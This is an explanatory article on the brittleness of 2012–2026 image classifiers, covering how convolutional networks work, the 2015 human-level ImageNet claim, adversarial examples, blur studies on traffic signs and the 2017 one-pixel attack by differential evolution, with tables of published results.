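# Brittleness of image classifiers: blurred stop signs, one-pixel changes and rotated school buses

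## How image classifiers worked and were judged up to 2015

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "frog". From 2012 the leading classifiers were convolutional networks, a type of neural network that slides small filters over an image. By early 2015 one group's error rate on the field's main test had dropped below a published human figure. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers showed that classifiers of this kind could fail when somebody blurred a photograph, changed one pixel or turned a familiar object to an unusual angle. This weakness is commonly called brittleness. A brittle classifier performs well under the tested conditions but fails sharply after a change that would hardly affect a person's judgment. Far stronger models have since replaced these classifiers.

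### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the program as a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue. Each number is normally a whole number from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), and a medium grey is (128, 128, 128). An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Many programs first divide each number by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1 and the smallest possible step is about 0.004. The program receives only these numbers, with nothing to mark which pixels belong to the object and which to the background.

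A convolutional network first applies filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch that is dark on the left (value 10) and bright on the right (value 200), the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. Over a patch of even colour, it is 0. The sums from all positions form a map of where the image has vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. One layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces its own map.

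The program then sets every negative number in the maps to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, successive filters would be equivalent to one larger filter. The next step is pooling, in which the program typically keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block. This halves the width and height of the map and discards some detail about exact position. The filters of the following layer run over these smaller maps, so they respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those combinations. In the last few layers, each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer instead of sliding a filter over it. The final layer outputs one score per label.

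AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that popularized convolutional networks in 2012, had five layers of filters followed by three fully connected layers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which examined AlexNet for weaknesses, lists 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 1,000 output scores in the last.

Raw scores can be any size. A formula called softmax turns them into confidences between 0 and 1 by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Here is an example with three labels.

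| Label | Score | e to that power | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4 | 54.6 | 0.844 |
| Frog | 2 | 7.4 | 0.114 |
| Ship | 1 | 2.7 | 0.042 |

Suppose a change to the picture lowers the horse score to 3 and raises the frog score to 4. The confidence for "frog" rises to 0.705 and that for "horse" falls to 0.260. Because of the exponential, modest changes in the scores produce large changes in confidence. The confidences also always add up to 1, so this classifier would divide all its confidence among horse, frog and ship even for a photograph of a teapot. A confidence of 0.84 for "horse" measures how far the horse score is above the others, so finding out whether 84 in 100 such images really contain horses requires counting them.

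The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. For each labelled training image, the program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the confidence it gave the correct label. In the example, a confidence of 0.844 in "horse" gives a loss of 0.17, and a confidence of 0.260 gives a loss of 1.35. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to compute how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, did this in batches of 128 images and went through about 1.2 million photographs about 80 times.

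### Test images from the same source

Two collections of images recur in the experiments. The smaller is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 of these images, and the test set has the other 10,000, with 1,000 chosen at random from each class. An early convolutional network misclassified 18% of the test images, or 11% with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images to the training set.

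ImageNet has over 14 million labelled photographs, but an "ImageNet score" nearly always refers to the 1,000 classes used in an annual contest that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered photographs for the contest from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each showed the object in question. From 2012 the contest had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress and 100,000 test images. The classes are an odd mixture that includes 120 breeds of dog, "restaurant", "velvet" and "hook".

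Each photograph has a single label even if it shows several things. A picture of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry", and a classifier cannot tell which of the two the organisers chose. The contest therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess.

Testing on held-out images, which play no part in training, guards against rewarding a program that has merely memorised its training set. The ImageNet organisers also kept the test labels secret, so teams had to submit their answers to a server. But the organisers collected the validation and test images by the same method as the training images, in one batch that they split at random. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that developers almost always draw the held-out set at random from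 the same pool as the training data, whereas a deployed system is likely to meet inputs that differ in some way from both, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The held-out score, which everyone quoted in 2015, is a fair estimate of performance only on images like those in the original pool.

### The human-level claim

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell quickly, from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012 and 6.7% for Google's GoogLeNet in 2014, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In February 2015 He and colleagues at Microsoft reported 4.94% on the contest's test images, below the human figure of 5.1%, and described this as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task. The textbook credits ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with 3.57%, but the February result came first. He and colleagues also pointed to earlier work that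 had matched or beaten people on narrower tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs.

The 5.1% human error rate came from one volunteer. Russakovsky and colleagues had two volunteers practise on the 1,000 classes and then label test images through a web page, written by Karpathy, that showed 13 example photographs for every class. The first volunteer practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Many of the errors came from not knowing the classes well enough. Of the first volunteer's errors, 37% were confusions between similar species or breeds, and 24% arose because the volunteer did not realise the right class was on the list.

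Compared with this, a lead of 0.16 percentage points is very small. In a sample of 1,500 images, chance would shift a 5.1% error rate by about 0.6 points either way. The 4.94% also came from combining six networks, and the best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images. He and colleagues were more careful in their text than in their title. They wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases trivial for people.

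A later and larger comparison suggests that the claim was about five years early. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people over a year-long experiment and found that only models from 2020 matched the best of them. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet, and 11% higher on ImageNetV2, a newer test set. The contest had already retired its classification task in 2017, when the winning error reached 2.25%.

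In the 2014 comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues went through GoogLeNet's roughly 100 errors by hand. Thirteen involved photographs with filters that distorted contrast and colour, and a few involved unconventional viewpoints, such as a rotated image. People coped better with both. The organisers expected filters and rotations to be among the easier problems to fix.

### Adversarial examples

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues instead held a trained network's weights fixed and adjusted the image. They took a correctly classified picture, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network return that label, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because the exact smallest change is too hard to compute, they minimised a sum of two terms, the size of the change and the loss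 for the wrong label, and tuned the balance between the two until the network returned that label.

The method worked on every image they tried. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel's value, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples. A theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), credits the researchers with first observing them. However, Gokhale's university lecture *Robustness of Neural Networks* lists another group's paper from the same year as theirs and related work going back to 2004.

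Two further experiments, both on small non-convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, showed that the adversarial changes had a different effect from random noise. Noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes made the digits hardly readable for people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. With the adversarial changes, it classified none correctly. The team also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data and tested one on adversarial examples made for the other. At their original strength, these examples caused an error rate of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the team made the changes about 40% stronger, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The weakness was therefore partly shared between networks that had no training images in common.

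Confidence scores did not help detect these errors either. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a faster search to alter test images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier mislabeled 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

Anyone who searches for a small change has to say what "small" means, and two measures matter for the later experiments. L0 is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much. L-infinity is the furthest that any single value moves, regardless of how many move. The two can disagree completely, as some changes to a 32 by 32 image show:

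| Change | L0 (pixels changed) | L-infinity (on the scale 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| One black pixel becomes white | 1 | 255 |
| Every value rises by 2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| The whole picture turns by 90 degrees | nearly all 1,024 | up to 255 |

Goodfellow and colleagues limited L-infinity. In their best-known demonstration, they changed each value in a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. Neither measure tracks human judgement very well, as the last row of the table shows. A quarter turn is a very large change by both measures, but people would still recognise the object.

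Gokhale separates adversarial examples, which an algorithm has manipulated, from natural out-of-distribution ones. A natural change such as rain, blur or noise is called a corruption when nobody chose it to cause an error. Error rates for adversarial examples and corruptions measure different things. If a search for adversarial examples succeeds on 90% of images, then 90% of images have a misclassified neighbour close by, but that figure doesn't measure how often a camera would produce such a neighbour. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and still lie near virtually every test image, and admitted that they did not know how often such examples occur. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since an experimenter may also search through natural changes, such as camera angles, for the worst one.

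### Classifiers, detectors and vehicles

Lohn takes "brittle" to mean that a component works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and he doubts both claims. Even on ordinary test images, the classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 tries, which is poor by the standards of safety engineering. In his view, their accuracy also fell gradually, not suddenly, as the images grew less like the training data. This second objection is a fair reason to be wary of the word, but it concerns averages. Accuracy over thousands of images can fall gradually while the label of any one image changes from right to wrong in a single step, and much of the work on brittleness studies those sudden changes.

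Image classifiers, object detectors and driving systems can fail in different ways. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, usually one in which the object is large and prominent. An object detector has to find every object of interest, draw a box round each and label it. It can therefore also miss an object or report one that is not there, so the ImageNet contest scored detection separately. A driving system contains detectors, but it works with a stream of images, often has radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and has other software that decides when to brake.

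A classifier's error rate is not the failure rate of the machine that uses it. Lohn calculates that if every misread image counted as a failure of the whole machine, a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the loosest aviation standard, one failure in a thousand hours. He also explains that engineers can build a system that is more reliable than any of its parts, provided that the parts do not all fail for the same reason at the same time.

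## 2016: Blurred photographs and blurred road signs

Blur is common, because a moving hand, a moving subject or a badly set lens can cause it. A lens that is out of focus blurs every picture the camera takes. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four leading networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs at nine strengths of blur. All four lost accuracy quickly, even at moderate blur. One of them, VGG-16, recognised a Persian cat in a sharp photograph but labelled it "toy poodle" after a slight blur. Lower contrast and JPEG compression reduced accuracy much less, and compression had little effect until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

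### How blur removes detail

In a sharp photograph, each pixel records light from one small patch of the scene. If the lens is out of focus, or something moves while the shutter is open, light from neighbouring patches overlaps and each pixel records an average. The weights in this average add up to 1 and form a small grid called a kernel. The kernel slides over the image as a network's filter does, but its weights depend on the lens or the movement.

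For defocus, the kernel is a disk, which is an image of the lens opening, with equal weights inside its radius and zero outside. A disk of radius 8 covers about π × 8² = 201 pixels, so each has a weight of about 0.005. For steady motion, the kernel is a straight line as long as the movement, and for a shaking camera it is a wandering curve. Many experiments use a Gaussian kernel, whose weights decrease from the centre in a bell curve. The standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets its width.

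A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the camera moves sideways by four pixels, so that each new value is the average of four neighbours:

| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes 1 pixel wide | 0, 240, 0, 240, 0, 240, 0, 240 | 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 |
| Stripes 4 pixels wide | 0, 0, 0, 0, 240, 240, 240, 240, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 60, 120, 180, 240, 180, 120, 60, 0 |

The narrow stripes turn into an even grey, while the wide stripes remain visible but with gradual edges. If the brightness of the stripes rises and falls in a smooth wave that repeats every P pixels, averaging over L pixels multiplies the contrast by exactly sin(πL/P) / (L × sin(π/P)). With L = 4, this factor is 0 for a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, 0.65 for 8 pixels, 0.91 for 16 and 0.98 for 32, so blurring removes fine detail before large shapes.

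Some of this loss is permanent. Blurring a row of plain grey at 120 would give the same result as blurring the narrow stripes, so no program could tell from the blurred row alone which one was photographed. A classifier may therefore make errors on blurred photographs because they no longer contain the information it needs, or because it never learned to use what is left.

### Retraining on blurred photographs

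Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tried to separate these two causes in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They pointed out that people tend to upload only the best of several shots, so ImageNet's training and test photographs were mostly sharp.

The researchers resized each validation photograph so that its shorter side had 384 pixels, applied a blur kernel and rounded the pixel values to whole numbers. They then resized the photograph again before giving it to VGG-16. Most of their results are for a shorter side of 256 pixels, which shrinks a blur radius of 8 pixels to about 5.3. The table gives top-5 accuracy for the original network and for three versions that they trained further on different mixtures of images.

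| Test images | Original network | Trained on sharp images and four strengths of defocus | Trained on defocus of radius 8 only | Trained on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 90.59% | 16.10% | 90.56% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48% | 89.44% | 67.03% | 87.79% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97% | 87.01% | 88.43% | 82.36% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 80.78% | 60.52% | 88.84% |
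| Sideways motion, 8 pixels | 83.32% | 80.66% | 28.02% | 88.52% |

At radius 8, the original network's error rate was 39%, more than four times its error rate on sharp images. A milder blur, the four-pixel sideways motion from the worked example, lowered accuracy by less than two points, to 89.11%.

These figures depend on the size of the picture given to the network, because enlarging a blurred photograph also enlarges the blur. With a shorter side of 512 pixels, accuracy at radius 8 was only 22.52%, although the two sizes gave almost the same result on sharp images. ResNet, a newer design from 2015, also lost accuracy, falling from 92.89% on sharp images to 66.14% at radius 8.

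The network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the labels, where p is the confidence in each label. Entropy is zero when one label has all the confidence, and it rises as the confidence spreads out. The average was 1.18 for sharp images, 2.61 at radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. An even split between about three labels would give an entropy of 1.18, and an even split between about 45 would give 3.80. In contrast, a network mislabelled the adversarial examples of Goodfellow and colleagues with high confidence. A program could use low confidence as a warning and ask for another photograph, though these averages don't rule out confident mistakes on particular images.

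Further training recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers trained the existing network for three more passes through the training set, leaving some images sharp and blurring the others at radius 2, 4, 6 or 8. Accuracy at radius 8 rose from 60.97% to 87.01%, recovering 26 of the 30 points lost, while accuracy on sharp images fell by only 0.3 points. The blurred images must therefore have retained most of the information needed to classify them.

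A second experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers gave a deblurring program the exact blur kernel and passed its output to the original network. On a subset of the images, accuracy rose from 61.57% to 87.00%, almost the same as the 87.15% that the retrained network achieved on the blurred pictures without deblurring. Deblurring took about four minutes per image, and nobody would know the exact kernel outside an experiment.

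The clearest evidence comes from the network further trained only on heavily blurred pictures. It was the most accurate network at radius 8, but its accuracy on sharp photographs fell to 16.10%. Sharp photographs contain more information than blurred ones, so missing detail cannot explain that failure. The network did badly on pictures unlike those in its latest training.

Training on one kind or degree of blur did not always help with others. A network trained on sharp images and defocus of radius 4 improved only to 66.90% at radius 8. Training on the defocus mixture lowered the result for sideways motion from the original network's 83.32% to 80.66%. The researchers' explanation is that defocus removes fine detail in every direction, whereas sideways motion removes it in only one. Training on camera shake improved the results for every kind of blur in the table, perhaps because the random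 paths run in many directions.

Blur also did more lasting damage when the task required exact outlines. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover. The score fell from 70.0% on sharp images to 23.1% at a blur radius of 8, and further training raised it only to 43.0%. More of the loss may be permanent in this task because blur smears the boundaries that the network has to find.

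### People and networks on the same blurred dogs

People also find blurred pictures harder to recognise, so a network's errors under blur count as brittleness only if people do clearly better on the same images. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The participants first looked through 25 examples of each breed, which they could consult again during the test. They averaged 92.9% accuracy on sharp photographs, after the researchers excluded one person who scored 8%.

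Three networks, including VGG-16, were about as accurate as the participants on sharp photographs but far less accurate on blurred ones. Further training on blurred images helped the networks, but the participants were still much more accurate. The networks and the participants also made different mistakes. The networks without further training assigned most of the heavily distorted pictures to one or two breeds.

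This result seems to conflict with the near-complete recovery that Vasiljevic and colleagues reported, but the dog experiment had only 250 training photographs, against about 1.2 million for ImageNet. Dog breeds also differ in fine details of coat and face, which blur removes first, whereas many ImageNet classes look nothing like each other. The participants had a lifetime's experience of seeing things out of focus.

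The scoring may also have widened the gap. Participants and networks saw each picture at its blurriest first, and a correct answer also counted for all the milder versions. A person who made a new random guess at each of the five blur strengths would have a 41% chance of being right at least once, while a network that gave the same breed each time would gain nothing from the extra attempts. The experiment is good evidence that people were better at recognising blurred dogs, but how much better is less certain.

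### A stop sign 15 pixels wide

Road signs are a harder case than most ImageNet photographs because they are small in the picture when a vehicle first needs to read them. An object's width in pixels is its real width multiplied by the lens's focal length in pixels and divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.76 m wide is about 15 pixels wide at 50 m (1,000 × 0.76 / 50), and its 0.25 m letters are 5 pixels high.

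The four letters share those 15 pixels, so each letter and the gap beside it take up fewer than four. A defocus blur of radius 2 is about five pixels across and mixes each letter with its neighbours and the red background. If white strokes fill a third of the band of lettering and the rest is pure red, (255, 0, 0), the average colour is (255, 85, 85), a pale red. The word disappears, leaving a red octagon with a paler stripe across the middle.

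A blurred stop sign may still be recognisable by its distinctive shape and colour. But two speed limit signs may differ only in their digits, so the same blur could make them impossible to tell apart.

The problem also shrinks as the vehicle approaches. At 25 m the stop sign is 30 pixels wide, and at 10 m it is 76 pixels wide with letters 25 pixels high. A blur of the same size in pixels does little harm at the closer distance.

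Driving straight ahead causes very little motion blur at long range. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, the sign stands 3 m to one side of its path and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second. At a distance of 50 m, the sign moves about 0.2 pixels across the picture. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole scene shifts sideways by about 3.5 pixels, which is enough to merge the letters.

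### Simulated blur, dirt and rain

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built two large collections of traffic sign images, CURE-TSR and CURE-TSD, to measure such effects. They took street video from Belgium, added scenes from a game engine and used visual effects software to simulate conditions such as lens blur, dirt and rain. Both collections cover 14 types of sign, including stop signs. CURE-TSR contains cropped pictures of single signs for classifiers, and CURE-TSD contains whole video scenes for object detectors.

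Each condition has five levels, which the researchers set by eye. Level 1 does not affect how well a person can see the signs, but level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. Failures at level 5 are weak evidence of brittleness because a person might fail too.

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 unaltered pictures of signs. Only one was a convolutional network, and it had just two layers of filters. At the most severe level, lens blur and Gaussian blur each reduced the accuracy of every classifier by at least 27%. Darkening reduced accuracy by a few percent at most, because the classifiers adjusted the brightness of each picture first. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the blur increased, which fits Lohn's point that average performance tends to decline gradually.

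Data augmentation was less successful here than it had been for VGG-16. The researchers added 3,080 altered copies of training pictures, and average accuracy fell by 0.45%. Altered pictures from the game engine worked better and improved the average result of all seven classifiers. Temel and colleagues suggest that the first attempt failed because it added no new signs, whereas the game engine pictures added new angles and lighting.

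Detection proved much harder. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 competition in which 19 teams tested their detectors on CURE-TSD. Over all conditions, the winning entry found only 32% of the signs (a recall of 0.32), and 55% of its reports were correct (a precision of 0.55). The four best entries all did worse on smaller signs.

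Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, examined the two best entries on the real video alone:

| Condition | Recall, first system | Recall, second system | Change in average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered video | 0.29 | 0.07 | – |
| Lens blur | 0.12 | 0.08 | −45% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.03 | 0.08 | −70% |
| Dirty lens | 0.04 | 0.07 | −71% |
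| Rain | 0.00 | 0.05 | −87% |

The large percentage declines in the last column are relative to an average recall of only 0.18. The two systems missed more than four fifths of the signs even in unaltered video. Almost all of the decline comes from the first system, because the second found so few signs to begin with that its recall could not fall much.

The second system's recall rose slightly under both kinds of blur. Temel and colleagues suggest that blur may remove fine detail that had caused false detections. But the system's precision fell from 0.65 to 0.54 under lens blur, meaning that a larger share of its detections were false, which does not support this explanation. These results show that rain and dirt can disable a weak detector, but are poor evidence about the systems in commercial vehicles.

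### Using several frames or rejecting bad ones

A vehicle's camera normally captures a sign in many frames as the vehicle approaches. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps networks recognize signs despite camera faults. They applied 11 settings of blur and 12 other camera faults to German, Belgian and Italian collections of signs, then compared networks that used one frame with systems that combined the results from three.

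With three frames, accuracy under blur reached 100% on the German collection. But the systems only had to sort those signs into eight broad groups, based on features such as shape and colour, which survive blur best. The result therefore does not show that a system could read the number on a blurred speed limit sign. Three frames also did not solve the problems caused by ice, a broken lens or extreme brightness.

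Trying to clean up a blurred picture can make it harder to classify. In a test on CURE-TSR, Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, found that a small convolutional network correctly classified 86.9% of signs with lens blur. Applying standard noise-removal filters lowered accuracy to between 70% and 73%, as might be expected, since such filters smooth the picture and remove still more detail.

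Kaur and colleagues got a better result, 91.3%, by discarding the worst pictures instead, but that figure counts only the pictures the system kept. In the data they used to choose the cut-off, only 20% of the blurred signs passed. Discarding a bad frame is useful only if a better one arrives in time. Their measure of quality also requires an undamaged original for comparison, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

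### Small signs in 2026

A much larger test from March 2026 suggests that small signs are now less of a problem. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled TS-1M, a set of more than a million images of signs from around the world in 454 categories. They trained 19 models on it and tested them separately on images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. The stop sign in the earlier example would be this small at any distance beyond about 25 m.

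| Model | All test images | Images under 30 by 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.60% | 87.68% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.28% | 90.88% |
| CLIP | 95.33% | 93.13% |

ResNet50 is a version of the 2015 network, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. CLIP, which learned to match images with text before its training on signs, lost 2.2 points on the small pictures, while ResNet50 lost 4.9. But before the training on TS-1M, CLIP classified only 6.64% of the test images correctly when given just the category names.

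The models did worse on small pictures of rare signs than these figures suggest. When every category counts equally, however few images it has, ResNet50's accuracy falls from 86.3% on the full test to 77.7% on the small pictures, and CLIP's falls from 90.8% to 85.8%.

Zhao and colleagues selected the pictures by size, so the test measures blur only indirectly, and some of the pictures may be perfectly sharp. The training images also included copies with added blur and noise, which prepared the models for similar problems. The results show that models with suitable training can recognise most very small signs, including many whose lettering must be hard to make out.

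None of these studies reports a particular stop sign that a system misread because of blur alone. CURE-TSR includes blurred stop signs, but its published results give no separate accuracy for them. The altered stop sign that became famous in discussions of brittleness had stickers that researchers had designed to cause an error, and was not blurred.

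## 2017: A horse classified as a frog after one pixel changes

In October 2017 Su, Vargas and Sakurai, of Kyushu University in Japan, showed that changing one pixel was often enough to make a network mislabel a picture. In one of their examples, a network labelled a horse "frog". The best-known adversarial examples of 2013 to 2015 had altered almost every pixel, as blur does. Goodfellow and colleagues explained errors such as the panda labelled "gibbon" by arguing that many tiny changes, all pushing the scores in the same direction, add up to a large one. By that reasoning, changing a single pixel should hardly matter.

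### Critical pixels

The idea of changing a single pixel was about a year old. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked a pixel at random, gave it an extreme value and called it critical if the label changed. They used only pictures that the network had classified correctly. On each picture, they made half as many tries as it has pixels, which is 512 for a CIFAR-10 image.

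At Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images were critical, but this setting used impossible values. Programs often rescale pixel values before the network receives them, so that black becomes a small negative number and white a small positive one. The researchers replaced the chosen pixel's values with 100 or −100, far brighter than white or far darker than black. Any weighted sum that includes such a number will depend mostly on it. At the mildest setting, with values of 1 or −1, they still found some critical pixels. Changing one made the network classify an automobile as a truck, and changing another made it classify a cat as a dog.

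Larger pictures were harder to make classifiers mislabel. For ImageNet photographs, the two researchers changed random sets of 50 pixels out of about 50,000. They also developed a more careful search that kept every pixel value within the valid range, but it had to change more pixels, about 0.5% of an ImageNet photograph on average. This left open how often changing one pixel would be enough if the new colour had to be valid.

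### Searching by differential evolution

A 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can be set to any of about 16.8 million colours, which makes about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues could not try them all, so they used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a group of guesses and combines them to produce better ones.

Each guess, or candidate, consists of five numbers: the pixel's column (x), its row (y) and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 candidates and needs only the confidences that the network outputs, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Szegedy and colleagues had needed the network's weights to work out how to change each pixel. This program applies each candidate to a copy of the picture, runs the network and records the confidence in the true label,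 or in a wrong label that it is trying to produce.

In every round, the program makes one new candidate to compete with each old one. It picks three candidates a, b and c at random and computes a + F × (b − c), where F is a fixed number. According to *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), Su and colleagues set F to 0.5 and left out crossover, a common extra step that mixes the numbers of the new candidate with those of the old one. Here is one update:

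| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 14 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| b | 20 | 18 | 250 | 120 | 60 |
| c | 12 | 22 | 150 | 100 | 160 |
| b − c | 8 | −4 | 100 | 20 | −100 |
| a + 0.5 × (b − c) | 14 | 12 | 250 | 50 | 40 |

The program now changes the pixel in column 14, row 12 to a strong red and runs the network on the image. Suppose the old candidate had lowered the confidence in "horse" to 0.81 and the new one lowers it to 0.62. The new candidate then replaces the old one. If it had lowered the confidence less, the program would have kept the old one.

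Subtracting c from b adjusts the step size automatically. While the candidates are scattered over the picture, their differences are large and the search makes long jumps. Once they gather around a vulnerable spot, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The formula in the 2017 paper seems to have a plus sign instead of a minus, which is probably a misprint. With a plus, the three candidates above would produce row 34 of a 32-row picture and a red value of 400.

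The search lasts at most 100 rounds, or 40,000 runs of the network. On CIFAR-10 images, it took 12,400 to 20,000 runs on average, depending on the network.

The method limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. On average, a successful attack changed each of the pixel's three colour values by 123 to 145 out of 255. The change is as small as possible by the L0 measure but very large by L-infinity. A person might well notice a bright dot in such a small picture but would still see a horse.

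### How often it worked

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. The percentages in the last three rows are success rates for changing the label to any wrong one.

| | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Kaggle images, differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
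| Kaggle images, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test images, differential evolution | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The most quoted result is the average for the Kaggle images, which is about 68%, though the figure has varied a little. The 2018 survey recorded an early figure of 70.97%, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong labels, while later versions of the paper give a confidence of about 74%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives 71.66% for Network in Network instead of 72.85%, and only the lower number produces the average of 67.97% in the paper's abstract. These differences are negligible compared with the effect of the choice of pictures.

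Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning contests, has its own version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which includes many pictures that had been blurred, rotated or given bad pixels before the search began. Su and colleagues also included pictures that the network had misclassified without any change. For the original test set, they used 500 pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the search changed the labels of 113, 176 and 157 of them. The average confidence in the wrong label was between 54% and 60%.

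The misclassified pictures can explain only a small part of the difference. The All Convolutional Network got 13.06% of unaltered images wrong. Even if all of those counted as successes, the search would still have succeeded on 64% of the rest (55.65 out of 86.94). The same calculation gives 69% for Network in Network and 57% for VGG-16. All three rates are far above the results on the original images.

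The number of attempts does not explain the difference either. On the Kaggle images, the researchers ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels and counted a success if any of them worked. A search for one particular label succeeded 17% to 23% of the time. They scored 300 of the original images the same way, with a somewhat smaller search, and the success rates were 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, almost the same as before. Su and colleagues suggest that the labels of the original pictures were harder to change because the networks were more accurate and more confident on them. They had also altered two of the networks slightly between the experiments, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The fair figure for ordinary, correctly classified pictures is between about a quarter and a third, not two thirds.

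Random search helps to show how common the vulnerable pixels were. It worked on half the Kaggle images for the All Convolutional Network but on fewer than a sixth for VGG-16, where differential evolution therefore made a much bigger difference. The paper is inconsistent about the length of the random search, which it describes as 100 random changes per picture in one place and 80,000 evaluations, the same as for differential evolution, in another. Vulnerable combinations of place and colour must be plentiful if 100 blind guesses were enough for half the pictures, but they could be very rare if it took 80,000.

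Some errors were much easier to produce than others. Cats readily became "dog" but almost never "automobile". For one picture of a dog, changing one pixel could produce any of the nine wrong labels, each with nearly 100% confidence. Changing more pixels worked more often, and three were enough to make the All Convolutional Network misclassify 86.53% of the Kaggle images.

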